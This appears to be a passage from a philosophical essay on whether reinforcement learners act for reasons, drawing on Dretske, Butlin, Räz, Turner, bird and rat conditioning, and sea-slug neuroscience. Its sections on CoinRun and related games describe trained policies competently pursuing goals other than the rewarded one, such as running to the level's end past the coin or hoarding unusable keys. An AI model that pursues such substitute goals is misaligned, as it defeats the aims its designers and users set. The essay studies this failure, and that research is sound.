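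Other systems learn their own model. R-Max, an algorithm from 2002, explores its environment and fills in two tables, one recording which states follow which outputs and the other recording rewards. It then works through the possible sequences of outputs, up to a fixed number of steps ahead, and begins the most rewarding one. R-Max counts as an agent because, as in Q-learning, learning makes a2 the chosen output because of what it leads to. Q-learning passes information about reward backward from a4 to a2, while R-Max computes forward from a2 to a4.

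Butlin (2023) goes further in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, arguing that reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those which search forward through a model are capable of something that "may reasonably be called action for reasons".

The devaluation test for rats shows what forward search adds. Suppose a trained Q-learner has estimates of 10 for a4 and 9 for a2, and then a4 stops producing reward. Over a series of episodes that begin in s2, its estimate for a4 falls to about 0. Its estimate for a2 stays at 9, because each update changes only the estimate for the output just produced. When the system returns to s1, it therefore produces a2. The estimate for a2 drops below 2 only after three unrewarded passes, falling from 9 to 4.5, then 2.25, then about 1.1.

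A system that keeps its model up to date would change one entry in its reward table, recalculate and choose a3 the first time it returned to s1. It resembles the rats that stopped pressing for food that had made them ill, while the Q-learner resembles those that kept pressing. It seems fair to describe the difference as "action for reasons", since the outcome's current value affects what the model-based system does. Peter Railton made a similar connection in a 2017 paper on the capacity to act for a reason. Sripada's *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* lists that paper among works that treat people as reinforcement learners.

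These verdicts fit together awkwardly. A planner whose model came from its programmer can search forward just as well as R-Max, and it would switch to a3 just as quickly if the programmer corrected the entry for a4. So it has the ability that raises R-Max from minimal agency to action for reasons, yet it doesn't count as even a minimal agent. Only the learning requirement, which Butlin grants to Dretske, produces this result.

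Butlin seems to have shifted his emphasis since. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of teaching slides on his later work, he now calls something an agent if it can produce outputs that its sensitivity to instrumental value may explain. This still excludes image classifiers and systems whose useful behavior comes wholly from their designers' knowledge. It also excludes one-off changes that improve a system's behavior by luck.

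### Goals and functions

Agents can succeed or fail at what they do, unlike glaciers, which aren't supposed to do anything. Hearts can also succeed or fail, but they aren't agents. Butlin explains the difference by saying that a heart has a function, while an agent has goals.

Butlin adopts the view that a part has a function because of effects that explain why it is still there. Hearts persist because earlier hearts pumped blood. Training similarly preserves the connections in a network that have the right effects and changes the rest. Not everything that persists because of its effects has a function, though. A leak in a gas hose may persist because the gas poisons anyone who comes to repair it, but leaking isn't the hole's function. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who deals with such cases by listing the processes that can create functions. The list includes natural selection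 and learning from feedback, so the connections that lead from AlexNet's panda pattern to the label "panda" have a function.

Goals belong to whole systems and require a more specific history. The feedback must include the next input as well as a reward. The system must store information about which feedback followed which inputs, and use it to change itself in ways that usually bring more reward. Under these conditions, the system can produce a type of output because of what that type has contributed to reward over whole episodes. If DQN moves a paddle to the left because such moves have led to higher scores, it has the goal of a higher score. A move that leads to a lower score then counts as a failure, even if every part of the network is working as usual.

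This is an advantage over accounts on which anything can have a goal, since nothing in a rock's history would make rolling downhill its goal. But Butlin uses "goal" in a minimal sense. He says he isn't describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal's behavior to be goal-directed rather than habitual. A rat that presses a lever out of habit for food it no longer wants can still have the goal of getting food, because of how it learned to press.

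The account also ties goals closely to reward, but *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that a system trained with a reward function may not adopt that function as its own goal. Butlin can reply that his kind of goal comes from the training process, so the system doesn't have to adopt anything. But then knowing a system's goal in this sense may not tell you what it will do in a new situation.

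The other reason is that some goals may not be about reward. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, call the idea that all goals amount to maximizing a reward signal one of the field's dogmas. Butlin's definition mentions only "a specific form of feedback", which could include feedback other than reward, but he develops it only for reward.

### Whether a one-step learner acts

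The verdict on bandit problems is probably the most doubtful part of Butlin's view. Suppose a woman moves to a new town, tries its three bakeries and ends up going to the one with the best bread. Her choice on Monday makes no difference to what the bakeries sell on Tuesday, but buying the bread is plainly something she does. Butlin can answer that his definition concerns the learning process, and that the woman's way of learning can take account of later consequences even if none matter here. But this leaves open whether a simple program acts if it can learn only which lever gives the most reward.

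Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, reaches a different verdict on a very similar program. In the paper's "invasion game", an attacker shows an arrow and then moves left or right, and a defender must move the same way to block the attack. The defender is a program with four connections, one from each of the two arrows to each of the two moves. All four start with a weight of 1, so each move has a probability of 0.5 at first. In a simple version without forgetting, a successful block adds 1 to the weight of the connection that produced it. After one successful move to the right on seeing a right arrow, the probability of making that move the next time the arrow appears is 2/3. After eight, it is 9/10.

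Räz holds that agency requires control, and that a system controls its behavior only if the mechanism producing that behavior belongs to the system. In the first round, the defender's move comes entirely from the designers or from chance. After training, the probabilities of its moves come from the program's own successes instead. Räz concludes that they are "up to the model" and that its moves are actions, though very rudimentary ones. On this view, a program with the right responses built in would not be acting, even though it would block every attack from the start, and neither would a program that always moved at random.

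The defender's move doesn't affect which arrow comes next, so by Butlin's definition the trained program isn't an agent. The two accounts agree about Räz's next example, a maze in which the program has 46 possible positions and gets a reward only when it reaches the goal. Each connection the program uses "glows" for a while afterwards, and the final reward strengthens each connection in proportion to its remaining glow. Over many runs, the average route falls from several hundred steps to around 15, close to the minimum of 14. Moves early in the route gain strength because they led toward the goal, so they have instrumental value. For Räz, though, the program was already acting in the simpler game, and the maze mainly shows that learning becomes necessary in practice when there are too many situations for designers to provide for.

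Räz also considers a program that repeats a move if it worked and switches to the other move if it failed. Such a program would cope well if the arrows suddenly reversed their meaning. Räz denies that it acts, because its designers fixed its response to every possible history. But designers also fixed the rule by which the defender's weights change, as Räz acknowledges. The switching program learns from consequences too, although it remembers very little. The difference between the program and the defender seems to be one of degree. That may be acceptable for an account on which control passes to the system gradually.

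One of several reasons to favor Räz over Butlin on one-step learning comes from Monte Carlo control, another method that Butlin accepts as sufficient for agency. A system using it plays many complete episodes, records the total reward that followed each output in each state, averages the totals and favors the outputs with the highest averages. In the worked case, it would find that a total of 10 follows a2 and a total of 2 follows a3. It never represents that a2 leads to s2. A program that averages the payouts of slot machines could do the same arithmetic. It would be odd for the program to be an agent in a maze but not in front of slot machines, when only its surroundings differ.

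Butlin could reply that the surroundings are part of the history and that agency depends on history. In the maze, an output has a high average because of the states it leads to. This reply is consistent, but it makes agency depend on something that had no effect on how the system learns.

Exploration raises another difficulty. Suppose one lever has given a reward of about 5 on every pull and a second lever is untested. A program that pulls the second lever to find out whether to use it later gives up a likely 5 now for the chance of more reward in future. This looks like instrumental behavior, although the pull changes only the program's record of past rewards and not the levers. That record can count as part of the program or as one of its inputs, depending on where one draws the boundary of the system, and Abel and colleagues say every measurement of agency involves choosing such a boundary.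 If the record counts as an input, each pull affects the next input, and Butlin's reason for excluding bandit programs no longer applies, at least to those that explore in this deliberate way.

A causal test supports the same conclusion. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of agency on work by Kenton and colleagues, who define an agent roughly as a system that would change its policy if it were aware that its decisions affected the world differently. A bandit program passes this test if "aware" means only that it receives the payouts. If two levers swapped payouts, it would gradually switch from one to the other. AlexNet can't pass in a comparable way, because its training feedback didn't come from any effect of its labels on the world.

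So DQN seems to differ from AlexNet in two ways, and Butlin's definition requires both. DQN learned from the consequences of its outputs, and it learned to use some outputs as means to later rewards. The bandit program and Räz's defender have only the first feature. Learning from consequences may be enough for action, since it also separates the trained rat from the patient with the knee jerk. Learning about means is a better candidate for what separates systems with goals from those without.

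The rat probably passes Butlin's stricter test. A press only puts food in the tray, and the rat still has to go there and eat it, so the press is a means to an end. The bird that eats red pellets is a harder case because its peck brings the food at once. Butlin leaves applying his proposal to animals for later work, but says it would count in the proposal's favor if most animals turned out to be agents and most other organisms did not.

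Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, give a related reason for caring about history. They distinguish dispositions such as fragility, which a vase has without doing anything, from abilities such as tying shoelaces, which someone acquires by practicing and adjusting to feedback. They argue that reinforcement learners can have such abilities, while systems that follow fixed logical rules have only dispositions like the vase's. But they accept that a physical duplicate of a skilled creature would have the same skills at once, and they think practice matters largely because abilities in living things fade without it. Their view supports the idea that learning from consequences is important to agency, but not Räz's stronger claim that nothing can act without it.

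Such learning also gives a system only limited control. Sripada stresses that a reinforcement learner doesn't choose its reward function. Designers or biology set it in advance, and the system can't revise it by learning, because the function defines what counts as an improvement. If it rewards cheese more than grapes, a system with accurate estimates that makes no mistakes will go for the cheese. Sripada concludes that such a system can't be truly responsible for what it does. Räz can accept much of this, because a program's path through a maze can be up to the program even if its goal is not. That is probably enough for minimal agency, since few people would deny that a rat acts just because it never chose to like food.

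### Whether training by reward makes a policy an agent

Researchers routinely call the product of reinforcement learning an "agent". In *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, Turner objects that this assumes what one ought to find out, like a detective who refers to one of the suspects as the criminal. Training produces a policy, a mapping from inputs to probabilities of outputs, and Turner recommends calling it that until there is evidence about how it works. The field was using the word "agent" by 1995, long before the rise of deep learning, so the usage doesn't reflect a discovery about what reward does to large networks.

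Turner thinks "agentic" properly describes a policy that works by something like internal planning toward a goal it represents. Turner considers several reasons to think that reward tends to produce such policies, and finds most of them weak. One of the reasons is that a policy's present behavior often affects its later training data, which is close to the feature that Butlin's account relies on. Turner still leans toward thinking that reinforcement learning combines a network's existing abilities to pursue goals, but regards this as an empirical question.

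One reader who disagreed with the essay argued that the two kinds of training do differ, because rewards arrive so rarely. A network that learns by prediction gets a detailed correction for every output, which leaves little room for anything else to develop. A system with sparse rewards can hardly make progress unless it learns outputs that lead to later success, so it is more likely to form inner states that work like goals. Another reader preferred to keep the established word "agent" and remind people that an agent may be only a bundle of reactions to situations.

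Others wanted to apply the word "agent" to something larger than the policy. One reply to *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* suggested that it fits the policy in training together with its learning method and ways of exploring. A later review similarly held that the whole training process arguably learns about an environment, forms a plan (the policy) and carries it out, whereas the finished policy may be useless in an environment different from the one it trained in.

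Turner and Butlin are mostly answering different questions. Turner asks how a policy computes its outputs, while Butlin asks why it came to produce them. DQN can be an agent in Butlin's sense even though it does little that could be called planning. So Turner's caution doesn't refute Butlin, but it does mean that someone who accepts Butlin's definition can't assume that a policy plans, represents a goal or will pursue the same thing elsewhere just because it was trained with reward.

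Butlin concludes that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, but on his account an output is an action only if sensitivity to instrumental value helps to explain it. A Q-learner with γ set to 0 has undergone reinforcement learning, but none of its outputs would meet this standard. In other systems, some outputs may meet it and others may not. If a network first learned to predict text and only later received rewards, one would have to find out which kind of training produced a given output.

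## What a learned state represents and which new behavior it explains

Knowing what kind of training produced an output doesn't tell us what the system represents when producing it. Two conditions may occur together throughout training, so a reward that depends on one comes just as reliably with the other. Dretske needs the learning history to favor one of them, because an inner state can be wrong only if it is supposed to indicate something definite.

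Dretske's critics use one of his own examples against him here. Monarch butterflies store a foul-tasting substance from the milkweed they feed on, and a bird that eats one quickly learns to avoid them. The bird then also avoids viceroys, which look like monarchs but, in the example, taste fine. The question is whether the bird is mistaken about the viceroys.

### The monarch and the viceroy

Lockery and Stich suppose that during its training the bird also ate a viceroy or two, and one monarch that happened not to have stored the substance, all without ill effects. Call the state that occurs when the bird sees any of these butterflies C, and the avoiding movement M. There are at least three things that C might represent, and the choice decides when the bird is wrong:

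| What C represents | Noxious monarch | Harmless monarch | Viceroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A noxious monarch | right | wrong | wrong |
| A monarch | right | right | wrong |
| Anything that looks like a monarch | right | right | right |

Dretske's formula is that C represents the condition whose indication explains why C came to cause M. Lockery and Stich apply this formula to the butterflies and conclude that C must represent noxious monarchs, since the bird was punished only for eating those. A simple test supports this conclusion. The bird would have learned at least as fast if C had never occurred for viceroys or harmless monarchs, but it would not have learned at all if C had never occurred for noxious monarchs.

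They think this answer conflicts with common sense, and they use the rat as an example. Suppose that pressing in the light brings food on only, say, 3 presses out of 10. The flashes of light that go with food correspond to the noxious monarchs, so on this answer C should represent only those flashes. But they think the rat has learned about the light, and that C represents all of its flashes. Otherwise, they argue, we can't explain why the rat keeps pressing when no food comes.

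This argument is weaker than it looks. Under Dretske's formula, C can represent only a condition that it indicates. C occurs with food on only 3 flashes in 10, so it doesn't indicate the rewarded flashes, even loosely, but it does indicate the light. Dretske can therefore give the natural answer about the rat. The other answer wouldn't leave the unrewarded presses unexplained either, since the rat might press on those occasions because C misrepresents them.

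The reply doesn't work for the bird. If viceroys and harmless monarchs are rare, C correlates strongly with all three classes, and the formula is needed to determine which one C represents. "Noxious monarch" then seems a better answer than Lockery and Stich allow. We can reasonably say that the bird takes a viceroy for something that tastes foul, but the word "monarch" is strange because the species affected the bird only through the butterfly's looks and taste.

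Lockery and Stich have another argument, which applies to both animals. The mechanism that produces C responds the same way to rewarded and unrewarded flashes, so it seems more natural to say that C represents both. But the mechanism also responds the same way to monarchs and viceroys. If C represents everything that the mechanism responds to in the same way, it represents everything that produces it, and the bird can never be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because C's content would then be "a monarch or a viceroy or anything else that produces C".

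Dretske's strict definition of indication makes the difficulty worse. It says that C indicates monarchs only if the probability that a monarch is present, given C, is 1. If C sometimes occurs for viceroys, the probability is lower. C therefore never indicated monarchs, let alone noxious ones, and learning can't have recruited C for indicating them. Dretske could say that the bird learned in a meadow without viceroys, where C did indicate monarchs, and made its mistakes elsewhere. Lockery and Stich rule this out by having the bird eat viceroys during training.

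### Attempts to narrow the content

Dretske relies on the learning history to select one part of what C indicates. This works in Rupert's case of the person who sometimes mistakes horses for cows, because cows and horses differ in what they do for someone who wants milk. The learning history doesn't help to select between two descriptions that fit the same successful occasions.

Rupert also argues on methodological grounds against contents that contain "or". Suppose someone who greets John every day says "Hi, John" to a stranger called Tom. If the inner state behind the greeting represents "John or Tom", no mistake occurred. Rupert compares assigning this content to overfitting in statistics, where a model follows past data so closely that it fails on new data. "John or Tom" fits the greetings so far, but next week the same person may greet somebody else who looks like John.

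The argument works against lists that grow with each mistake. It works less well against "anything that looks like a monarch", which isn't a list and predicts new cases rather well. For example, a bird with this state will presumably avoid a painted paper monarch too. To exclude this broad content, we have to consider why avoiding these things helped the bird, as well as what it will avoid next.

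A theory that allows for false beliefs might still not solve the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who hears the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" and thinks of a dog. The question caused the thought, but the thought isn't about the question, and the person has made no error. So a theory of content has to exclude some causes from a thought's content even when they don't produce mistakes.

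The philosopher Valerie Hardcastle argues that the problem lies in the idea of function. Dretske relies on this idea but never defines it, and Hardcastle argues that what he seems to mean by it doesn't fit the data on conditioning. Hardcastle proposes tying function to the changes that learning makes in the brain. To explain behavior, we would then need only the conditions in the world that are paired with activity in a neural circuit and the movement that the circuit triggers. The animal's goals would sometimes determine which conditions matter.

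For the bird, the goal of avoiding foul tastes would presumably pick out the noxious butterflies. That is a sensible way to choose, and it depends partly on what the bird wants rather than on C alone. But if the pairing and the movement are the only facts we need, it isn't obvious that we also need to call the bird mistaken about viceroys. Lockery and Stich leave open whether belief and misrepresentation are useful in explaining animal behavior, but they accept that a bird's history and surroundings explain why it avoids viceroys when another bird of the same species doesn't.

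Human beliefs pose a harder problem for Dretske's account. Oedipus believed that Jocasta would be a good person for him to marry, but not that his mother would be. Jocasta was his mother, so any reward that depended on the presence of one depended on the presence of the other, and no history of reward could have given him one belief rather than the other. People also have beliefs about things they can't recognize. Fred may believe that the stone in his wife's ring is a diamond even if he can't tell diamonds from fakes. Lockery and Stich conclude that Dretske's account covers only very crude beliefs. Their conclusion seems right for beliefs that come directly from conditioning.

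### A coin at the end of the level

Researchers have since studied a similar problem in a video game, where they can move the reward and see what happens. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin ended the episode and gave a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. A program kept generating different levels, so a network couldn't succeed by memorizing a few routes. But during training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

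The researchers then put the coin in random places. The networks still dodged enemies and crossed gaps, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which a policy keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues something other than what it was rewarded for.

A character that keeps running right will hit many coins by accident, so the score alone can mislead. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a network on 100,000 *CoinRun* levels and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that chose at random between running and jumping to the right got it in 55.50%, and the network's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the network's character kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind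 it.

"Go right" and "go to the wall" also coincided during training, so Langosco and colleagues separated them by making the wall passable. The character ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The system has an actor, which selects moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic, however, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and in a comparison of 950 images, the visibility of a coin made no discernible difference to those values. The same rewards had evidently trained the actor and the critic to respond to different things.

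These tests show fairly clearly that if the network had a state indicating the coin's position, that state had not gained control of the character's movement. But the butterfly problem arises again for the state that did control it. Suppose that state occurs when the way to the right is open. Reward depended on the coin, so by Dretske's formula one could argue that the state represents the coin as lying to the right. The network would then still be pursuing the coin, but with a false belief about where it is. Langosco and colleagues instead describe the same behavior as competent pursuit of the wrong goal.

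The second description fits the tests better. A system that wanted the coin and wrongly thought it was on the right should turn back when it sees the coin on the left. The network kept running even though the coin was in its input. But the first description captures what the behavior was once good for, and Dretske thinks content depends on that. So on his account, the network may have a content that doesn't help predict what it will do next.

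Langosco and colleagues define a policy's goal without reference to its history. They ask which hypothesis better predicts the policy's path, that it is heading for some goal or that it is a fixed set of responses. In a small grid world, their test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy was goal-directed when it reliably went to the place where its goal used to be. The probability was about 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one path and got lost when it started elsewhere. Their definition is close to the view that present organization determines agency, since the test uses only what the policy does now.

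But the training history strongly affects which state gains control. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, networks pursued it much more reliably in the tests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for a network to go after coins anywhere. Dretske would predict this, because once the coin is not always at the end of the level during training, a state that indicates the coin leads to reward more often than one that indicates the end of the level.

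Armstrong and colleagues resolved the ambiguity differently. Their system compared the old levels with unrewarded experience in new ones and produced two hypotheses about what had earned the reward, roughly "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end". The past rewards fitted both equally well, so choosing between them required information beyond the rewards. A person could choose by looking at two pictures. After that single choice and some further training, the system got the coin in 71.70% of the test levels.

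### What later networks learned to pursue

Reward can also leave open which feature of a single object matters. Langosco and colleagues trained a network to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Color mattered more than shape in this test. The network went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding mazes where it had to cross the line to get there.

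Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency in a much larger experiment, where shape generally guided networks more than color did. They trained the networks in small mazes to reach an object with a particular shape and color, such as a red cross, and then trained some of them further with a different object. They tested each network on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes for each pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

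The choices were also surprisingly consistent with one another, although nothing in training required this. For 108 of the networks, Brown and Young used some of the pairs to give each object a score, much like a chess rating. The scores correctly predicted which object a network would reach more often in 89.73% of the held-back pairs.

Their explanation borrows from psychologists' models of conditioning. Each feature has a value, and an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises its total toward a target, and more noticeable features take a larger share of the rise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target is 1 and that shape takes four fifths of any rise and color one fifth:

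| Feature | After red crosses | After red, then black crosses | After black crosses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross shape | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.8 |
| Red | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 |

When training on black crosses begins, the shape is already worth 0.8, so only 0.2 is left to share out, and black gets a fifth of that. After this training, a red cross is worth 1.16 and a black cross 1, so the network would tend to choose the red cross even though its latest training rewarded only black ones. Brown and Young observed the main effects behind this result, namely that earlier values persist and that an established feature hinders the learning of a new one. A version of their model that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order mattered less than one might expect.

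All of this supports Dretske in one way, because a network's past helps explain its choices long after its training has changed. But it also raises a difficulty for him. During training on red crosses, shape and color predicted reward equally well. The network favored shape because its design made shape easier to learn, not because of what either feature indicated about reward.

Other networks don't have a single goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a network that sometimes went to a piece of cheese and sometimes to the place where the cheese had been during training. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time, while a prediction from three features of the maze was right 82.4% of the time. One of these features, the straight-line distance to the cheese, helped predict the outcome even after controlling for the number of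 steps. Whether the network pursued the cheese seems to have depended partly on how close it looked.

The right training can prevent some of these failures. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compared training methods and checked that networks with low scores hadn't simply become incompetent. These networks did well in levels where the intended goal and its substitute coincided. In the other levels they pursued the substitute, although training had never rewarded the substitute itself.

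Means can become goals as well. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, keys opened chests and only opened chests gave reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the network went out of its way to collect keys it couldn't use. Occasionally it even tried to collect the pictures of keys that showed what it was already carrying. Butlin would presumably count collecting keys as an action, because the network learned to do it for its instrumental value, but collecting the extra keys was no longer a means to anything.

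### One belief, many behaviors

So far each case has linked one inner state to one kind of movement, but what a human belief leads to depends on the person's other beliefs and desires. Suppose you believe that someone has insulted you. Ludwig points out that if you are timid you may do nothing, and if you are easily angered you may return the insult, hit the person or begin to plan their downfall. You may also react differently to the same belief next week.

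Dretske ties the content of an internal state C to a single movement M. Ludwig objects that this content is irrelevant to explaining any other movement C later causes. Describing M more broadly doesn't help, because no description covers everything the belief might lead to, except perhaps "whatever a belief with this content causes". Learning could hardly recruit C to cause that, since C would need to have the content before it was recruited.

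Andrew Melnyk raised a similar objection in a 1996 paper that cites Dretske's *Replies to Critics* (1991). He gave examples of beliefs whose content seems to explain behavior, though Dretske's account apparently can't show how, and complained that the account can't be extended to novel behavior. In a reply the same year, Dretske admitted that he hadn't extended it but denied that this was impossible, and said that chapter 6 of *Explaining Behavior* was about exactly this.

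Rupert partly sides with Dretske, crediting the final chapters of the book with showing how indicators can contribute to a wide range of behavior. In Rupert's own example, a cell in the visual system that responds to edges at a certain angle helps someone see a table. The person may then put a cup on the table or push the table against the door to keep out intruders, and the cell contributes to both actions even though it isn't wired to either.

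This shows that one indicator can serve many behaviors, but not that its recruitment explains them. According to Ludwig, Dretske would instead have to say that learning recruits C for a role rather than a movement, so that C would cause different things in combination with different states. Ludwig argues that simple reinforcement can then no longer be the model. Food acts on the brain in the same way whatever C indicates, so Ludwig doubts that food could give C a role suited to its particular content.

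That doubt seems too strong. In the simple case, too, food acts on the brain in the same way, and what the rat learns depends on the light because food comes only when the light is on. The same could happen with combinations. Suppose that, while the light is on, the left lever gives food and the right lever gives water. Food would reinforce presses when the rat was hungry, and water would when it was thirsty, so C and hunger together would come to cause left presses, and C and thirst together would come to cause right presses. This requires only reinforcement, and C's indication of the light helps to explain both links.

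But the rat has practiced both combinations. Ludwig's objection is hardest to answer when the agent has never practiced the combination. For example, a woman reads on a sign that the bridge is closed, so she drives through the tunnel, calls her sister to say she will be late and decides not to buy frozen peas. She may never have believed before that the bridge was closed, and no reward has ever linked that belief to the tunnel, the phone or the peas.

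### Content in the connections

One way to extend the account is to look for content in the connections that learning leaves behind, as well as in states like C. Skokowski (1996), in *Mental Content and the Causal History of Neural Substrates*, starts from a simple version of Dretske's idea of information, on which B carries information about A if A causes B and B occurs only if A occurs. The argument then has three steps:

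1. A learning history H gives a network a set of connection strengths, or weights, W.
2. A network is extremely unlikely to have weights of this kind by chance, so W occurs only if H has occurred.
3. So W carries information about the kind of events that produced it.

Skokowski's example is a network that learned to tell the sonar echoes of underwater objects from those of rocks. H and W have to be types, because a different order of training examples would have produced slightly different weights but much the same performance. Skokowski thinks human brains acquire some implicit beliefs in this way, without the person's awareness, and calls the learning histories "environmental reasons" for the states they produce.

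The second step is the weak one, because chance isn't the only alternative to learning. The first butterfly problem also arises again, since the same echoes produced the weights whether we describe them as echoes from rocks or as sounds of a certain kind. But the proposal fills a gap in Dretske's account, which doesn't require any state of the rat to represent that pressing in the light brings food. Skokowski could say that the link between C and the paw carries this content.

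Skokowski's 2004 paper *Structural Content* adds that agents don't use such content explicitly when they reason about what to do. The content still helps explain their behavior, given what else they believe and want at the time. This partly answers Ludwig's objection, because the same learned connection can contribute to different behavior when other beliefs and desires change.

This explanation is only partial. A rat that presses a lever out of habit for food that has made it ill has a connection that carries the content "pressing brings this food", and it has also learned that the food is bad. It keeps pressing because it never combines the two pieces of content. The woman on her way to the bridge needs contents that she can combine, and content carried only by a connection seems to be the kind she can't combine.

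### How far past training reaches

New behavior can be either a trained response to a new situation or a response that nobody trained. Neural networks are often very good at the first kind. Shea, in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, describes a basic deep network as having learned a large set of dispositions to produce certain outputs for certain inputs, and thinks this is a good model of how people do some tasks automatically. The CoinRun networks crossed levels they had not been trained on. Dretske's account explains this kind of novelty well, along with characteristic failures such as the bird's avoidance of viceroys.

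The second kind includes most of what people do for reasons, and the account explains the concepts and abilities behind such behavior better than the behavior itself. The woman's past may explain how she came to recognize words on a sign, and perhaps how she came to have concepts of bridges and tunnels. To explain why this belief led her to take the tunnel today, we also need to say how her beliefs and desires now work together, which is a matter of her present organization. Dretske can still say that these states would have no content without their history, but here the history doesn't explain why the belief causes the movement.

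*Content, intention, and explanation* argues that Dretske's account leaves a related gap even if it is right about each single piece of behavior. People often perform a series of actions that fit together because each contributes to a goal. Someone booking a train ticket checks the calendar, compares prices and looks for a credit card. A separate history of reward for each step wouldn't explain why the steps occur together and in this order. Learning from delayed reward helps explain sequences that a system has practiced, as in the maze, but most people booking a ticket have never booked that exact journey before.

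A learning history may not give the agent a reason in the ordinary sense, one that counts in favor of the action from the agent's point of view. Ludwig, citing a 1990 paper by Dennis Stampe on desires as reasons, thinks it unclear whether Dretske's account provides such reasons. If a desire for food is only a state in which food strengthens certain links, it explains how the rat came to press but not what makes pressing worthwhile. A thirsty person who reaches for a glass, by contrast, sees some point in reaching for it. One could reply that the rat's past success counts in favor of pressing. That is a fairly good justification for a rat in an unchanged box, but a poor one for the network that runs past the coin.

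## Whether learning recruits inner states for what they indicate

Dretske's account depends on the factual claim that, through learning, a state that indicates some condition gains control of a movement because it indicates that condition. Only experiments can establish whether this happens, though philosophers can argue about whether it would make the movement an action. Lockery and Stich pointed out in 1989 that the claim requires identifiable states in the brain that indicate conditions in the world, identifiable sites that produce particular movements, and a kind of training that selectively connects one to the other. The best animal they found in which to look for all three was a sea slug.

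### Touch and tail shock in a sea slug

*Aplysia* is a marine slug with about 10,000 neurons, many of them so large and distinctive that researchers can find the same cell in different animals. If something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout, the slug pulls in the siphon and its gill. In part of the circuit behind this reflex, neurons that sense touch on the siphon connect directly to the motor neurons that produce the withdrawal. In the letters used for the rat, C is activity in a touch-sensing neuron, F is a touch at a certain place, and M is the withdrawal.

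Hawkins (1984), in *A Cellular Mechanism of Classical Conditioning*, reviews experiments with Eric Kandel and others that trained this reflex. One of them had three stages:

1. The researchers touched each slug on the siphon and on the mantle, a protective sheet over the gill. They chose the strengths of the two touches so that both caused about the same withdrawal.
2. They gave each slug 15 training trials with shocks to the tail. For one group, the touch on the siphon came half a second before the shock and the touch on the mantle came at other times. For the other group, they swapped the two touches.
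3. They tested both touches 30 minutes and 24 hours later.

The slugs withdrew more strongly than before from both touches, but significantly more strongly from the touch that had come just before the shock. This can't be because one of the two places is easier to train, since the places were swapped. Training worked best when the touch came half a second before the shock, and less well when it came one second before. It didn't work when the touch came two or more seconds before the shock, or after it.

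The researchers then repeated the training on single cells. They removed the nervous system, leaving it attached to the tail, and used an electrode to make one sensory neuron fire just before each shock. A second sensory neuron fired at other times or not at all. In one typical case, the signal that the first neuron produced in a motor neuron roughly doubled, while the signal from the second became slightly smaller. Across 33 experiments, the connection from the neuron that fired before the shock grew significantly more than the connection from the other neuron.

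The tail shock reaches all the sensory neurons in much the same way. It makes other neurons release serotonin and perhaps similar substances near the endings of the sensory neurons, so these neurons pass on stronger signals when they fire. This explains why the slugs also reacted more to the touch that didn't predict the shock. But the effect is larger in a neuron that has just been active, probably because calcium enters the neuron when it fires and makes an enzyme there respond more strongly to serotonin (Kandel, 2012, *The molecular biology of memory*). Later work found that changes in the motor neuron also contribute.

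Hawkins notes that, in principle, one neuron sending the same signal to every sensory neuron could produce these results. This bears on Ludwig's doubt that reinforcement could fit a state's role to its content, given that reinforcement acts on the brain in the same way whatever the state indicates. In the slug, a general signal has a selective effect because it combines with what each neuron was doing a moment earlier.

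The single-cell experiment fits Dretske's account less well in another respect. An electrode made the neuron fire while nothing touched the slug's skin, so the firing didn't indicate a touch, yet the connection grew as it does in a whole animal. Hofmann and Schulte would expect this, since they think the structuring cause is that two things occur together. In an intact slug, indication is still a cause one step further back, because touch makes the neuron fire.

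### Strengthening a link that already exists

The slug's training strengthened a connection that already existed, since the touch caused a weak withdrawal even before training. An electrician who installs a thermostat, by contrast, runs a new wire. Lockery and Stich considered whether this difference is a problem for Dretske's account and concluded that it isn't. The account requires only that what C indicates should help explain why this C, and not another, came to have so much influence over M. The connection can be new or can have been there all along with, as they put it, weak contacts.

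This seems right, and the rat's case may be more like the slug's than it looks. Hawkins cites recordings from other animals in which a stimulus produced activity in motor areas of the brain before any training. In some, conditioning raised that activity from just below the level needed for a movement to just above it. If the rat's brain works this way, C was already connected to the paw on the first day, but too weakly to move it.

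However, the slug's training explains less than the rat's does. It explains why a touch on the siphon causes a stronger withdrawal than a touch on the mantle, but not why a touch causes withdrawal rather than some other movement, because the slug inherited that response. Each withdrawal after training is partly a reflex and partly learned, and Dretske's account gives no obvious way to say how much learning makes the whole withdrawal an action.

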